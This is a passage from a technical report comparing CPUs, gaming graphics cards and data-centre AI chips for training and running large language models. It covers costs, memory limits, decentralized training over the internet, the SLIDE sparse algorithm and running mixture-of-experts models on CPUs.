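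A factor of two is well below Khan's range of 10 to 1,000, but it depends on the CPUs reaching 40% utilization. At the 16% that LineShine may have achieved, the developer would need about 280,000 Xeons, which would draw 210 megawatts and cost $3.9 billion to buy, more than four times as much as the B300s. The newest AI chips will probably widen the gap again. NVIDIA projects that training a very large mixture-of-experts model will take a quarter as many Rubins as older GB200 chips, which would save money if each Rubin costs less than four times as much as a GB200.

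LineShine, an existing CPU-only machine, provides a check on these numbers. At 40% of its 16-bit peak, it would finish the run in about 260 days. At its reported training speed, it would take about 750 days and use roughly 13 times as much electricity as the B300s. It could therefore do the job alone, but too slowly for a developer trying to keep up with competitors.

The network may be less of an obstacle than it seems, because each LX2 connects to the rest of LineShine at about 100 gigabytes per second, which matches the external network connection of a B300. But the B300 can also exchange data with seven neighbours about nine times as fast. With CPUs, the developer would have to divide the work into almost nine times as many pieces, and without such fast local links the CPUs would spend more of their time waiting for data from one another. Fugaku-LLM used only 13,824 CPUs and needed about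 1/3,400 of the computation in this example, so it is weak evidence that the approach would work at this scale.

### Why AI agents need more CPUs

Companies that buy AI chips are also buying more CPUs, but for different work. Besides producing text, an AI agent may search a database, run a program it has written and read the error messages. The language model runs on AI chips, while the database and the program are ordinary software and run on CPUs.

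AMD (2026) divides the demand into three jobs: running the agents' code in isolated environments called sandboxes, supplying AI chips with data, and running the general business software that agents use. AMD sells CPUs for all three, so it has a financial interest in the forecast. It bases its claim that one rack can support more than 40,000 agents on the number of threads the CPUs can run, not on a test with real agents.

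A rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin system has 36 CPUs for 72 GPUs, or one for every two, whereas CSET described a single CPU coordinating four or more AI chips. A planned Japanese data centre will have the same ratio as the Nvidia rack, with 13,750 CPUs and 27,500 GPUs. Nvidia also offers a separate rack of CPUs, and its DGX B300 server uses CPUs from Intel, a rival in AI chips.

Faster AI chips make CPUs more important. Suppose an agent spends ten seconds waiting for the model and five seconds running tests on a CPU. If a new AI chip makes the model ten times as fast, the model takes one second but the tests still take five, so the CPU's share of the time rises from a third to five-sixths. To keep the AI chip busy, the operator has to run more agents at once, which takes more CPUs.

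These CPUs add little computing power for the model itself. Even if each of the 36 CPUs in a Vera Rubin rack matched the Xeon's 262 trillion operations per second, together they would add about 3% to the GPUs' 16-bit speed.

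## Can gaming graphics cards replace data-centre AI chips?

Gaming cards are much better substitutes for AI chips than CPUs are. For work that fits on one card, they offer about as much speed for the money as a data-centre GPU. They do worse when a model is too large for one card, because each card has little memory and a slow connection to the others.

### One card against one chip

Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090 went on sale in January 2025 and is still the company's fastest gaming card. TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 6000 rumor points to a 2027 launch* reports a rumour that its successors will arrive in 2027. The table compares the RTX 5090 with the B300 and Rubin, the two Nvidia data-centre GPUs from the comparison with CPUs. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second, without sparsity.

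| | RTX 5090 | B300 | Rubin | B300 relative to the card | Rubin relative to the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit speed | 1,676 | 13,500 | 35,000 | 8 times | 21 times |
| 8-bit speed | 419 | 4,500 | 17,500 | 11 times | 42 times |
| 16-bit speed | 210 | 2,250 | 4,000 | 11 times | 19 times |
| 32-bit speed, no matrix units | 105 | 75 | 130 | 0.7 times | 1.2 times |
| Memory | 32 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB | 9 times | 9 times |
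| Memory bandwidth | 1.8 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 4.5 times | 11 times |
| Link to other GPUs, each way | 64 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 1,500 GB/s | 14 times | 23 times |
| Rated power | 575 W | 1,200 W | | 2.1 times | |
| Price | from $6,599 | about $70,000 | | 11 times | |

The card's speeds come from NVIDIA's technical description of the chip, and the figures for Rubin's memory and links come from NVIDIA's specifications. The card connects to the rest of the computer through PCIe 5, a standard expansion slot that runs at 64 gigabytes per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*. NVIDIA gives a total of 14.4 terabytes per second for the links between eight B300s, which is 900 gigabytes per second for each GPU in each direction. The B300's price is the same rough estimate as in the comparison with CPUs.

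The 8-bit and 16-bit figures for the card assume that it keeps the running total of each neuron's products in 32 bits. With 16-bit totals the card is twice as fast, so the B300's speed advantage at 16 bits falls from about 11 times to 5 times. But a 16-bit total can lose small products to rounding once it has grown large. Training therefore usually needs 32-bit totals, while inference can sometimes use 16-bit totals.

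The gaming card is more than four times as fast as the data-centre chip, the B300, at 8-bit integer arithmetic, which Nvidia has almost removed from the B300. Some compressed models use this format, so a hobbyist running one may see a much smaller gap than the one in the table.

Based on a 1,200-watt rating, the B300 does about five times as much 16-bit work per watt as the gaming card. Tom's Hardware lists the B300 at 1,400 watts, which would reduce its lead to 4.4 times.

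### Speed per dollar

The RTX 5090's launch price was $1,999, according to The FPS Review. By mid-November 2026, the cheapest one at a large American retailer cost $6,599, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* reports. This is what $1,000 buys at each price:

| Per $1,000 | RTX 5090 at launch | RTX 5090 in November 2026 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (trillion per second) | 105 | 32 | 32 |
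| 4-bit speed (trillion per second) | 838 | 254 | 193 |
| Memory | 16 GB | 4.8 GB | 4.1 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 896 GB/s | 272 GB/s | 114 GB/s |

At its launch price, the card offered more than three times as much 16-bit speed per dollar as the B300, but at its November price the two are equal. This comparison depends heavily on the B300's price, which is uncertain. At $40,000, the B300 would offer 1.8 times as much speed per dollar as the card at its November price, but still only about half as much as the card at its launch price.

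The card even offers more memory and bandwidth per dollar than a data-centre chip. Its weakness is that each GPU has only 32 gigabytes of memory, so any larger amount is split across separate GPUs.

One reason the data-centre chip looks poor value is Nvidia's profit. Epoch AI says Nvidia's AI chips carry relatively high margins and offer less performance for the money than some custom ASICs. It measures performance in bit-operations, the number of operations multiplied by their bit length, and finds that Google's TPU v6e offers the best value, at 3.6 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar. The RTX 5090 offered about 3.4 trillion at launch and offers 1 trillion now. This comparison favours the TPU because Epoch AI uses the price Google pays its suppliers, while the card's price includes the profits of Nvidia, the card maker and the shop.

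Chip prices also exclude the cost of the servers and the building, and gaming cards need more of both. It takes about 11 RTX 5090s to match the 16-bit speed of one B300. Running the 11 cards continuously for three years would use about $17,000 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with about $3,000 for the B300.

The earlier example, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, would take about 138,000 RTX 5090s at 40% utilization. They would cost $0.9 billion at November's price, the same as the 12,900 B300s that could do the job. The RTX 5090s would draw 79 megawatts, not counting the computers around them, while the B300s would need 24 megawatts in total. A buyer would also struggle to find that many cards at that price. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics card prices had risen 35% in three months, amid reports that the RTX 5090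 was in very short supply.

### How many cards does a large model need?

Epoch AI calculated that one RTX 5090 can hold a model of up to about 40 billion parameters if each is stored at 4 bits. The card has 32 gigabytes of memory, which equals 29.8 gibibytes, a slightly larger unit. The software takes about 2 gibibytes and the stored data for a conversation of 8,000 tokens takes 6.6, leaving about 21 for the model's weights. Each parameter needs about 0.54 bytes, including some extra data stored with the weights.

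Leading open models are far larger. NVIDIA describes Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, as having 1 trillion parameters. The table shows how many GPUs it takes just to hold a model of that size:

| Use | Bytes per parameter | Total memory | RTX 5090s | B300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference at 4 bits | 0.54 | 540 GB | 17 | 2 |
| Inference at 8 bits | 1 | 1,000 GB | 32 | 4 |
| Inference at 16 bits | 2 | 2,000 GB | 63 | 7 |
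| Training | about 16 | 16,000 GB | 500 | 56 |

Training takes much more memory because the system stores several numbers for each parameter. A common method stores the weight and its latest correction at 16 bits each, plus a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages of past corrections at 32 bits each. That makes 2 + 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 bytes per parameter. Each layer's results also take up memory because the backward pass needs them.

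For inference at 4 bits, the software on each card raises the number of cards needed from 17 to 19. They would cost about $125,000, slightly less than two B300s, so a small company could afford to run a trillion-parameter model this way. But the 19 cards would draw 11 kilowatts, too much for an ordinary household circuit.

Splitting a model between cards does not have to slow text generation much. Suppose one RTX 5090 holds the first half of Llama 3 70B's layers and another holds the second half. For each token, the first card reads its 17.5 gigabytes of weights, then sends the second card about 8,000 numbers (16 kilobytes), which PCIe can carry almost instantly. The second card then reads its own 17.5 gigabytes. Together the two reads take about 20 milliseconds, which allows up to 51 tokens per second, about twice the limit for a Xeon 6980P and less than a quarter of the limit for a B300.

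### Missing features, licences and rebuilt cards

Some differences between gaming and data-centre GPUs result from Nvidia's product decisions. Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* lists no support for NVLink, the fast connection between its data-centre GPUs. Nvidia's driver for the previous card, the RTX 4090, also blocked direct transfers between cards over PCIe, so data had to pass through the computer's main memory. In 2024 the start-up tiny corp published a modified driver that allowed direct transfers.

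The slower speed with 32-bit running totals appears to result from another such decision. The RTX 6000 Ada, a professional card with the same chip design as the RTX 4090, runs at full speed with 32-bit totals. Nvidia also reserves some features for professional cards in the current generation. It advertises that the RTX PRO 5000, for example, can act as two isolated GPUs, which is useful to a company that serves several customers from one card.

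Another obstacle is the licence for Nvidia's GeForce driver, which since 2017 has prohibited using the driver in data centres, except for blockchain work. The clause can deter an established cloud company, which has a business relationship with Nvidia and could face a lawsuit, but it does little to stop a buyer who keeps quiet about the cards or operates where Nvidia would find it hard to sue.

A gaming card's memory can be increased. Workshops in China have doubled the RTX 4090's memory from 24 to 48 gigabytes by moving its GPU onto new circuit boards with memory chips on both sides. With the extra memory, a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits needs 12 cards instead of 23. Nvidia sells a professional card, the RTX PRO 5000, with 48 or 72 gigabytes, so gaming cards have less memory partly because Nvidia wants to sell more expensive products to professionals.

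However, a rebuilt RTX 4090 still has the same memory bandwidth, about 1 terabyte per second, and still has no NVLink. Rebuilding therefore makes the card more useful for running models than for training them on large groups of cards.

### Why training needs constant exchange

Developers usually train a model on many GPUs by giving each group of GPUs a copy of the model and a different share of the text. Each group uses its share to calculate a correction for every weight. The groups then average their corrections and apply the result, which keeps all the copies identical, and repeat the process with new text.

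Without the averaging, each group would end up with a different model that had learned from only part of the data. Chips in a single data centre exchange updates several times per second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*.

The GPUs within each group also exchange a lot of data. Training Llama 3 70B takes about 1.1 terabytes of memory at 16 bytes per parameter. Four B300s can hold that, so one copy of the model fits in one server, where the GPUs exchange data at 900 gigabytes per second. The same copy needs 35 RTX 5090s, or five servers with up to eight cards each. Those cards would have to exchange intermediate results over PCIe and an ordinary network throughout the calculation.

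Larger training runs make the problem worse. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains that using more GPUs means moving more data each second, both within each GPU and between them. It estimates that, even with the best current technology, three-month runs above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP could not use their chips efficiently. Gaming cards would reach such a limit in much smaller runs because their links are slower.

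The internet is far too slow for exchanging corrections after every step. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* puts internet links at 100 to 1,000 times slower than those inside a data centre. Pluralis develops internet training, so it has little reason to exaggerate the difficulty. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, about 13,000 times slower than a B300's external network connection.

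Epoch AI applies this speed to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters:

- The developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates.
- Sending and receiving one 32-bit correction per parameter takes 2 × 671 billion × 32 / 60 million seconds, or about 8 days.
- All the updates together take about 5,000 years.

### How DiLoCo reduces the exchange

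DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, lets each participant train alone for a while before comparing results. Suppose two computers start with the same weight of 2.0 and take three steps on their own data:

| | Computer A | Computer B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| After step 1 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| After step 2 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| After step 3 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
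| Total change | −0.5 | −0.7 |

The computers now exchange their total changes. The average is −0.6, so both set the weight to 1.4 and begin the next round. They have communicated once instead of three times. The real method does this for every weight and also carries over part of the change from earlier rounds, which helps training move steadily in one direction.

The results differ from those of ordinary training because each computer takes its second and third steps without receiving the other's updates. But Douillard and colleagues found only a small loss of quality with up to 500 steps per round, which cuts communication up to 500-fold.

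Other techniques make each message smaller. A participant can round its changes to 4 bits, or send only the largest ones. In both cases, it can save the part it left out and add it to a later message, so that small changes are delayed instead of lost. Multiplying these savings for DeepSeek-V3 gives:

| Method | Total communication time |
|---|---|
| Exchange after every step, at 32 bits | 5,000 years |
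| Exchange after every 500 steps | 10 years |
| The same, at 4 bits | 15 months |
| The same, sending only a quarter of the changes | 4 months |

Participants can also cut some of the remaining waiting time by sending one part of the model while still training the rest. This would have helped in Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, one of the largest training runs over the internet, where participants trained for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes exchanging changes to the model, so they were waiting about 16% of the time.

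Four months is a plausible length for a training run, but the calculation is optimistic. Nobody has shown that all these savings can be combined without making a model of this size worse. DiLoCo also becomes less efficient with more participants. Going from one to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, a run with 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computation as a centralized one. Epoch AI describes this extrapolation as naive, and no experiment has come close to 10,000 participants.

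Memory is an even bigger problem for gaming cards. Each DiLoCo participant needs a full copy of the model. At 16 bytes per parameter, one RTX 5090 can train a model of at most 2 billion parameters, and each participant would need more than 300 cards to train DeepSeek-V3. DiLoCo is therefore better suited to connecting distant clusters than home computers.

### Splitting a model over the internet

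To use single cards for larger models, developers have to split the model itself. Each participant holds a few layers, receives the results of the previous layers, and sends its own results to the next participant. These transfers limit speed because they happen for every token. With a model width of 8,000 and 16-bit numbers, each token produces 16 kilobytes at every handover, so an upload speed of 60 megabits per second allows at most about 470 tokens per second. The corrections sent back through the model also use capacity.

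This problem is smaller for larger models. Doubling a model's width doubles the data at each handover but quadruples the arithmetic, so participants spend a smaller share of their time communicating. Pluralis has also found a way to compress the data between layers up to 100-fold, which would raise the limit to about 47,000 tokens per second. It used the method to train a model with 8 billion parameters, and it trained another with 7.5 billion on a network of volunteers.

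Reinforcement learning suits scattered hardware better. In this stage of training, a model that has already learned from text generates many answers to a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. Generating answers takes much of the computation, and participants can do it independently. They only need to download new weights occasionally, and using a copy that is two to five updates old does little harm. In Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, generating answers took four times as much computing power as updating the weights.

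### How large are the runs over the internet?

According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), large cloud companies may train across "multiple geographically dispersed clusters", while communities may train over the internet without central control. Cloud companies use AI chips and dedicated cables, so only community training could make gaming cards a substitute for data-centre chips.

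These were the main community projects at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI:

| Project | Developer | Parameters | Type of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | Full training on 1 trillion tokens |
| Protocol Model | Pluralis | 8 billion | Full training, with the model split between participants |
| Consilience | Nous Research | 40 billion | Full training |
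| Covenant72B | Covenant AI | 72 billion | Full training, still in progress |
| INTELLECT-2 | Prime Intellect | 32 billion | Reinforcement learning, more than 800 participating machines |

The first three used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. INTELLECT-1, at the bottom of this range, used about twice as much as Fugaku-LLM, the language model trained on Japanese CPUs, and about a hundredth of the estimate for Llama 3 70B. The largest centralized models of 2025, such as xAI's Grok 4, used about 1,000 times as much as these projects.

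Even these runs provide little evidence about gaming cards. About 30 contributors provided hardware for INTELLECT-1, which used up to 14 servers at once, each with eight H100s. The project showed that AI chips can train a model together over the internet. A same-sized network of gaming PCs would have had less memory per GPU and slower connections.

Epoch AI finds that the largest community training runs have grown about 20-fold per year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued through 2026, the gap in size would shrink from 1,000-fold to about 250-fold. At those rates, it would close about five and a half years after the end of 2025.

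Epoch AI doubts that growth can continue for that long. It expects developers to solve most of the communication problems, but sees the supply of computing power as a limit. The largest active network at the end of 2025 delivered 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 300 times less than a frontier data centre. To grow further, a network needs thousands of owners to contribute hardware that they could use or rent out for something else.

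### How much computing power do gaming cards hold?

Nvidia said in January 2024 that more than 100 million PCs and workstations had its RTX GPUs. The RTX 3070, a mid-range card from 2020, has a 16-bit speed of 41 trillion FLOP/s. If 100 million RTX GPUs were each that fast, their combined speed would be about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, equal to that of about 4 million H100s.

This estimate is rough, because many of the GPUs are slower laptop models, while newer desktop cards are faster. Epoch AI estimated the world's stock of AI chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon at 15.7 million H100-equivalents in late 2025, so the gaming cards would add about a quarter to it. They would also match more than a dozen of the largest data centres of that time, which had about 300,000 H100-equivalents each.

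The usable amount is far smaller. The RTX 3070 has only 8 gigabytes of memory, enough to train a model of 500 million parameters. Most owners also have no reason to leave their computers running for a stranger's project.

Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, is the best evidence of how many people might take part. At its peak, it reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined, but about a thousandth of what 100 million RTX 3070s could do at 32 bits. A network running at that speed could complete 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, which is similar to the computation used to train GPT-4 but well below that used for current frontier models. This comparison overstates what the network could do, because Folding@home divides its work into largely independent jobs, while training requires the participating computers to work together.

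Paying contributors could attract more hardware than relying on volunteers. Epoch AI values the equipment behind Bitcoin at about $30 billion, enough to pay for an AI data centre that could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Bitcoin's specialized chips cannot train neural networks, so the figure only indicates how much people will invest in a decentralized network that pays them. A decentralized training network would need a similarly reliable source of income, and its owners would probably spend that income on AI chips if they could.

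From these two examples, Epoch AI concludes that the largest community networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. It still thinks they are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

### When do frontier abilities run on one card?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with a gaming card that has enough memory can run the model at home without training it. In 2025, Epoch AI analysed how long such models take to match the best models in the world.

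Epoch AI took the best open models that fit on a top gaming card, up to 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. It fitted one trend line to their scores and another to the scores of frontier models, then measured the average distance between them:

| Benchmark | What it measures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Combined score from several tests | 6.3 months |
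| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Users' preferences between answers | 12.4 months |

For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA-Diamond in December 2024. In July 2025, LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74%.

The real lag is probably longer. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to optimize them for particular benchmarks, and the lag was longest on LM Arena, where users choose their own questions. The analysis also assumes conversations of 8,000 tokens. Models that reason at length can produce 20,000 tokens per answer, and storing the data for those tokens would take about 15 gibibytes. That would reduce the largest model that fits on an RTX 5090 from about 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion. The card has also become more expensive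 since the analysis, when it cost less than $2,500.

More recent figures cover open models of any size, including those that need a server. Epoch AI finds that the best of them have been four months behind the best closed models on average since January 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that this gap has widened slightly since October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a longer lag in cybersecurity, of six to seven months. Models that run on a single card lag at least this far behind, because a card can run only the smaller open models.

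Osman (2026) forecast in *The Desktop Frontier* that a model running on one RTX 5090 would match the large open model GLM 5.2 in roughly 18 months. If GLM 5.2 was about four months behind the frontier, the total lag would be around 22 months, nearly twice Epoch AI's upper figure. This is one speaker's prediction, but a lag longer than Epoch AI's estimate would not be surprising, because the best open models have grown to a trillion parameters while the top gaming card has had 32 gigabytes of memory since early 2025.

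## Can better algorithms make CPUs competitive?

In the comparisons so far, the CPU and the AI chip do the same arithmetic. A CPU could catch up if its software skipped most of that arithmetic, and for some neural networks this works. In 2019, a program called SLIDE trained one network 3.5 times faster on two CPUs than standard software did on an Nvidia V100. But a gaming card later ran the same algorithm much faster than a CPU, and less of the arithmetic in language models can be skipped.

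### Looking up the active neurons

Many networks set a neuron's sum to zero if it is negative. Such a neuron is inactive and contributes nothing to the next layer, so calculating its sum was wasted work. But it is hard to know which neurons will be inactive without calculating their sums first.

*SLIDE* (Chen, Medini and colleagues, 2019) predicts which neurons will be active using locality-sensitive hashing, which turns a list of numbers into a short code and usually gives similar lists the same code. A neuron's sum tends to be large when its weights resemble the input, so matching codes suggest that the neuron will be active, and finding a match takes little computation.

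Suppose a layer has four neurons and the code consists of two signs. The first is the sign of the first number plus the third, and the second is the sign of the second number plus the third:

| | Numbers | First plus third | Second plus third | Code | Neuron's full sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 5 | + + | |
| Neuron A | 2, 1, 3 | 5 | 4 | + + | 13 |
| Neuron B | 1, 4, 2 | 3 | 6 | + + | 15 |
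| Neuron C | −2, 1, −3 | −5 | −2 | − − | −9 |
| Neuron D | 3, −2, −1 | 2 | −3 | + − | −4 |

The input has the same code as neurons A and B, so the program calculates only those two sums. Skipping C and D doesn't change the result, because their sums are negative and would have become zero anyway.

Training with SLIDE repeats these steps:

1. Hash the weights of every neuron and file the neuron in a table under its code.
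2. Hash the input and look up the neurons with the same code.
3. Calculate only those neurons and treat the others as zero.
4. Compare the output with the right answer and correct only the weights of the active neurons.
5. Occasionally refile the neurons, because their weights have changed. SLIDE first does this after 50 updates, then less and less often.

One table would miss many active neurons, so for one of its test networks SLIDE used 50 tables, each with a different code of nine signs. If each sign matches with probability *p*, a neuron appears under the input's code in at least one table with probability 1 − (1 − *p*⁹)⁵⁰. That is 99.9% for a close match with *p* = 0.8, and 9% for an unrelated neuron with *p* = 0.5. The network had 205,443 output neurons, so 9% is still more than 18,000. SLIDE therefore searches the tables in random order and stops when it has enough neurons, about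 1,000 for this network.

The method also suits a CPU with many cores. Each core works on a different example and updates the weights without waiting for the others, since two examples rarely change the same weights. SLIDE kept the cores more than 80% busy, compared with 32% to 45% for TensorFlow, Google's software for neural networks.

### How much faster was it?

The 3.5-fold result comes from a network that takes one Amazon product and predicts which of 670,091 others a customer might want. It has 128 neurons in its middle layer but one output neuron for every product, so the output layer accounts for more than 99% of the calculation. For each example, SLIDE calculated about 3,000 of the outputs, or less than 0.5% of them.

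Chen and colleagues ran SLIDE on two 22-core Intel Xeons and TensorFlow on one V100. SLIDE took 2 hours and TensorFlow took 5.5, making SLIDE 2.7 times as fast. Better use of memory and vector instructions raised this to 3.5 times. On a second network, which labels web bookmarks, SLIDE was 1.8 times as fast before this tuning. SLIDE reached the same accuracy as TensorFlow after the same number of updates. Choosing outputs at random worked much worse, requiring about 20% of them for decent accuracy.

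Calculating 3,000 outputs instead of 670,091 cuts the arithmetic in that layer about 220-fold. But SLIDE was only about 10 times as fast as TensorFlow on the same CPUs, partly because hashing and fetching the active neurons' weights from scattered memory locations take time.

Daghaghi, Meisburger and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating SLIDE Deep Learning on Modern CPUs*, reduced this second problem by storing data and weights in continuous blocks. Their often-quoted speedup of "up to 7x" is over the older version of SLIDE on the same CPUs, not over a GPU. The table gives their results for a 48-core server and a 112-core server:

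| Task | New SLIDE relative to old SLIDE | New SLIDE relative to V100 | TensorFlow on the CPUs relative to V100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending Amazon products | 4.4 and 7.2 times | 3.5 and 7.8 times | 0.87 and 0.99 times |
| Categorizing Wikipedia articles | 2 and 3 times | 2.0 and 4.2 times | 0.80 and 0.85 times |
| Predicting nearby words | 3.5 and 3 times | 9.2 and 15.5 times | 0.79 and 0.89 times |

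These tasks seem to be a very poor test of a GPU, since the last column shows that the CPUs were nearly as fast as the V100 even without SLIDE. Daghaghi and colleagues tried to speed up the GPU with 16-bit numbers, but the software could convert less than 10% of the operations, so the V100's matrix units were little used.

The choice of hardware also favoured the CPUs. The V100 was a leading GPU in 2019, but the 2021 comparison still used it after Nvidia had released the A100. The 112-core server contained four CPUs and competed against a single GPU. High-end Xeons are expensive, and the pair in the 2019 test offered no clear saving over a V100. Intel, whose employees co-wrote both papers, had an interest in the result, although the researchers published their code.

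### Why SLIDE did not change AI training

If SLIDE's results had held for AI in general, controls on AI chips would have missed much of the hardware useful for AI. Supercomputers built from CPUs, such as Fugaku, could have trained leading models much more cheaply. Buyers could also have turned to the second-hand market, which is much larger for CPUs than for AI chips. Governments would have had to consider restricting ordinary server processors, which hospitals and banks also use.

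But the output layer holds a much smaller share of the weights in a language model than in the Amazon network. Llama 3 70B chooses among about 128,000 tokens, and its width is about 8,000, so its output layer has roughly 1 billion of the 70 billion weights. Skipping that layer would save about 1.5% of the arithmetic. To save much more, SLIDE would have to skip neurons in the other layers. Many language models use activation functions there that rarely produce an exact zero, so skipping neurons would change the result. The attention step would need a different method.

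SLIDE has remained a niche method, whereas the transformer spread to almost every area of AI within about three years. Even very large recommendation models, which should suit SLIDE best, have relied on GPUs for much of their training.

Two of SLIDE's developers, Anshumali Shrivastava and Tharun Medini, founded ThirdAI to commercialize this kind of training. The company announced that it had trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on CPUs. That is about a hundredth of GPT-3's 175 billion, and most of the parameters were in a lookup table that needs little arithmetic. The result is therefore not evidence that CPUs can train frontier models.

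### The same algorithm on a gaming card

The SLIDE experiments compared a sparse algorithm, which skips most of the network, on a CPU with a dense algorithm on a GPU. Because both the algorithm and the hardware differed, finding out which chip suits the sparse algorithm better required running it on both.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues, in *G-SLIDE*, rewrote SLIDE for an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming card, and compared it with the original on a 32-core Xeon. The table shows the time for one pass through the training data, with the sparse algorithm on the gaming card set to 1:

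| | Amazon products | Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse algorithm on the gaming card | 1 | 1 |
| Sparse algorithm on the CPU | 11.9 | 20.8 |
| TensorFlow on the gaming card | 25.6 | 6.8 |
| TensorFlow on the CPU | 48.9 | 12.7 |

On the Amazon task, the CPU running SLIDE again beat a GPU running TensorFlow. On the Wikipedia task, it was three times slower than the GPU and also slower than TensorFlow on the same CPU. The gaming card with the sparse algorithm was fastest on both tasks.

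The card's lead is overstated, though, because Pan and colleagues used the older version of SLIDE as their baseline. The improvements made with Intel sped up SLIDE 4.4 to 7.2 times on the Amazon task and 2 to 3 times on the Wikipedia task. Dividing the card's reported lead by these speedups leaves it about 1.7 to 2.7 times as fast on the Amazon task and 7 to 10 times as fast on the Wikipedia task. This correction is rough because the CPUs and training settings differed. Both sparse versions reached only about 90% of TensorFlow's accuracy in these tests.

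The CPU's lead over the V100 therefore came from having better software first. Once the GPU had similar software, its greater memory bandwidth and parallelism were an advantage again. A chip designed for this algorithm's hashing and scattered reads would probably do better than a gaming card.

### Can an algorithm resist special hardware?

This suggests that, as a rule, if an algorithm is valuable enough, someone will build a chip that runs it better than a CPU does. Designing a new chip takes a year or two, so the CPU's advantage would be temporary. Cryptocurrencies are the best-known challenge to this rule.

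ASICs quickly displaced CPUs and GPUs in Bitcoin mining. The designers of some later currencies wanted people to be able to mine with ordinary computers, so they looked for calculations on which ASICs would have little advantage. One approach requires many unpredictable reads from a large block of memory. An ASIC maker can speed up the arithmetic but has to use much the same memory chips as everyone else. If a CPU spends a third of its time on memory access that the ASIC cannot improve, then by Amdahl's law the ASIC can be at most three times as fast.

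Mining ASICs for such algorithms have typically achieved a roughly estimated advantage of around threefold, despite years of strong financial incentives. In video compression, Hameed and colleagues found a 500-fold gap in energy use between a simple general-purpose processor and an ASIC. So the rule does not hold for every algorithm, because some leave very little room for a specialized chip to improve on a general-purpose one.

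Neural networks are unlikely to resist specialized chips the way some cryptocurrency mining algorithms do. A currency's designers can freely add random memory reads or branching because the result of the calculation has no other use. AI developers want the most capable model for their money, so they prefer algorithms that run well on the fastest hardware. Training also includes a lot of independent arithmetic, even when a sparse method removes most of it. SLIDE has some of the scattered memory access that makes mining algorithms resistant, but a gaming card still ran it faster than a CPU.

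A developer without access to AI chips has more reason than its competitors to look for algorithms that suit CPUs. Those competitors could use the same algorithms on better chips, but the developer might not need to beat them. Suppose a training run costs $100 million on AI chips and $1 billion on CPUs, and a new algorithm cuts both costs tenfold. The gap is still tenfold, but the developer can now train a model on CPUs for $100 million that used to cost that much on AI chips. Export controls would still keep the developer behind the frontier, but they wouldn't prevent it from gaining that model's capabilities.

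### Mixture-of-experts models on CPUs

Language models now commonly skip inactive parts of the network, in a way that suits AI chips. A mixture-of-experts model groups its neurons into large blocks called experts. For each token, a small part of the network called the router selects a few experts and skips the rest. The selected experts still do ordinary matrix multiplication, and in a large batch the chip can process all the tokens for one expert together. SLIDE selects individual neurons instead, so it makes little use of matrix units.

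These models are nevertheless a good match for CPUs when one person is using them, because they need a lot of memory but only a small part of it has to be read for each token. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, has 1 trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion per token. At 4 bits, its weights fill about 500 gigabytes, which is too much for one B300 but fits in the ordinary memory of one large server. Each token requires reading only 16 gigabytes. A Xeon 6980P, with a bandwidth of 0.84 terabytes per second, could therefore generate at most about 52 tokens per second. That is about twice its limit for Llama 3 70B, even though Kimi K2.5 is 14 times as large.

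Adding a gaming card helps further. The card can hold the parts of the model that process every token, such as attention, while the experts stay in the server's memory. If these parts made up 12 billion of the 32 billion parameters, the card would read 6 gigabytes in about 3 milliseconds and the CPU would read the other 10 gigabytes in about 12 milliseconds. The limit would rise to about 66 tokens per second.

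Reading a long prompt is slower because arithmetic speed becomes the limit. A 10,000-token prompt takes 2 × 32 billion × 10,000 = 6.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. At 40% of their 16-bit peaks, a B300 would need about 0.7 seconds, the Xeon about 6 seconds, and an EPYC 9965, which has no matrix units, about 29 seconds. Users would have to wait each time an AI agent read new files.

Serving many people is harder still. Their tokens go to different experts, so the chip has to read more of the model at each step. If each token used a random 3.2% of the weights, 100 users together would need 1 − 0.968¹⁰⁰, or 96%, of them:

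| Kimi K2.5 at 4 bits on one Xeon | Weights read per step | Tokens per second for each user | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
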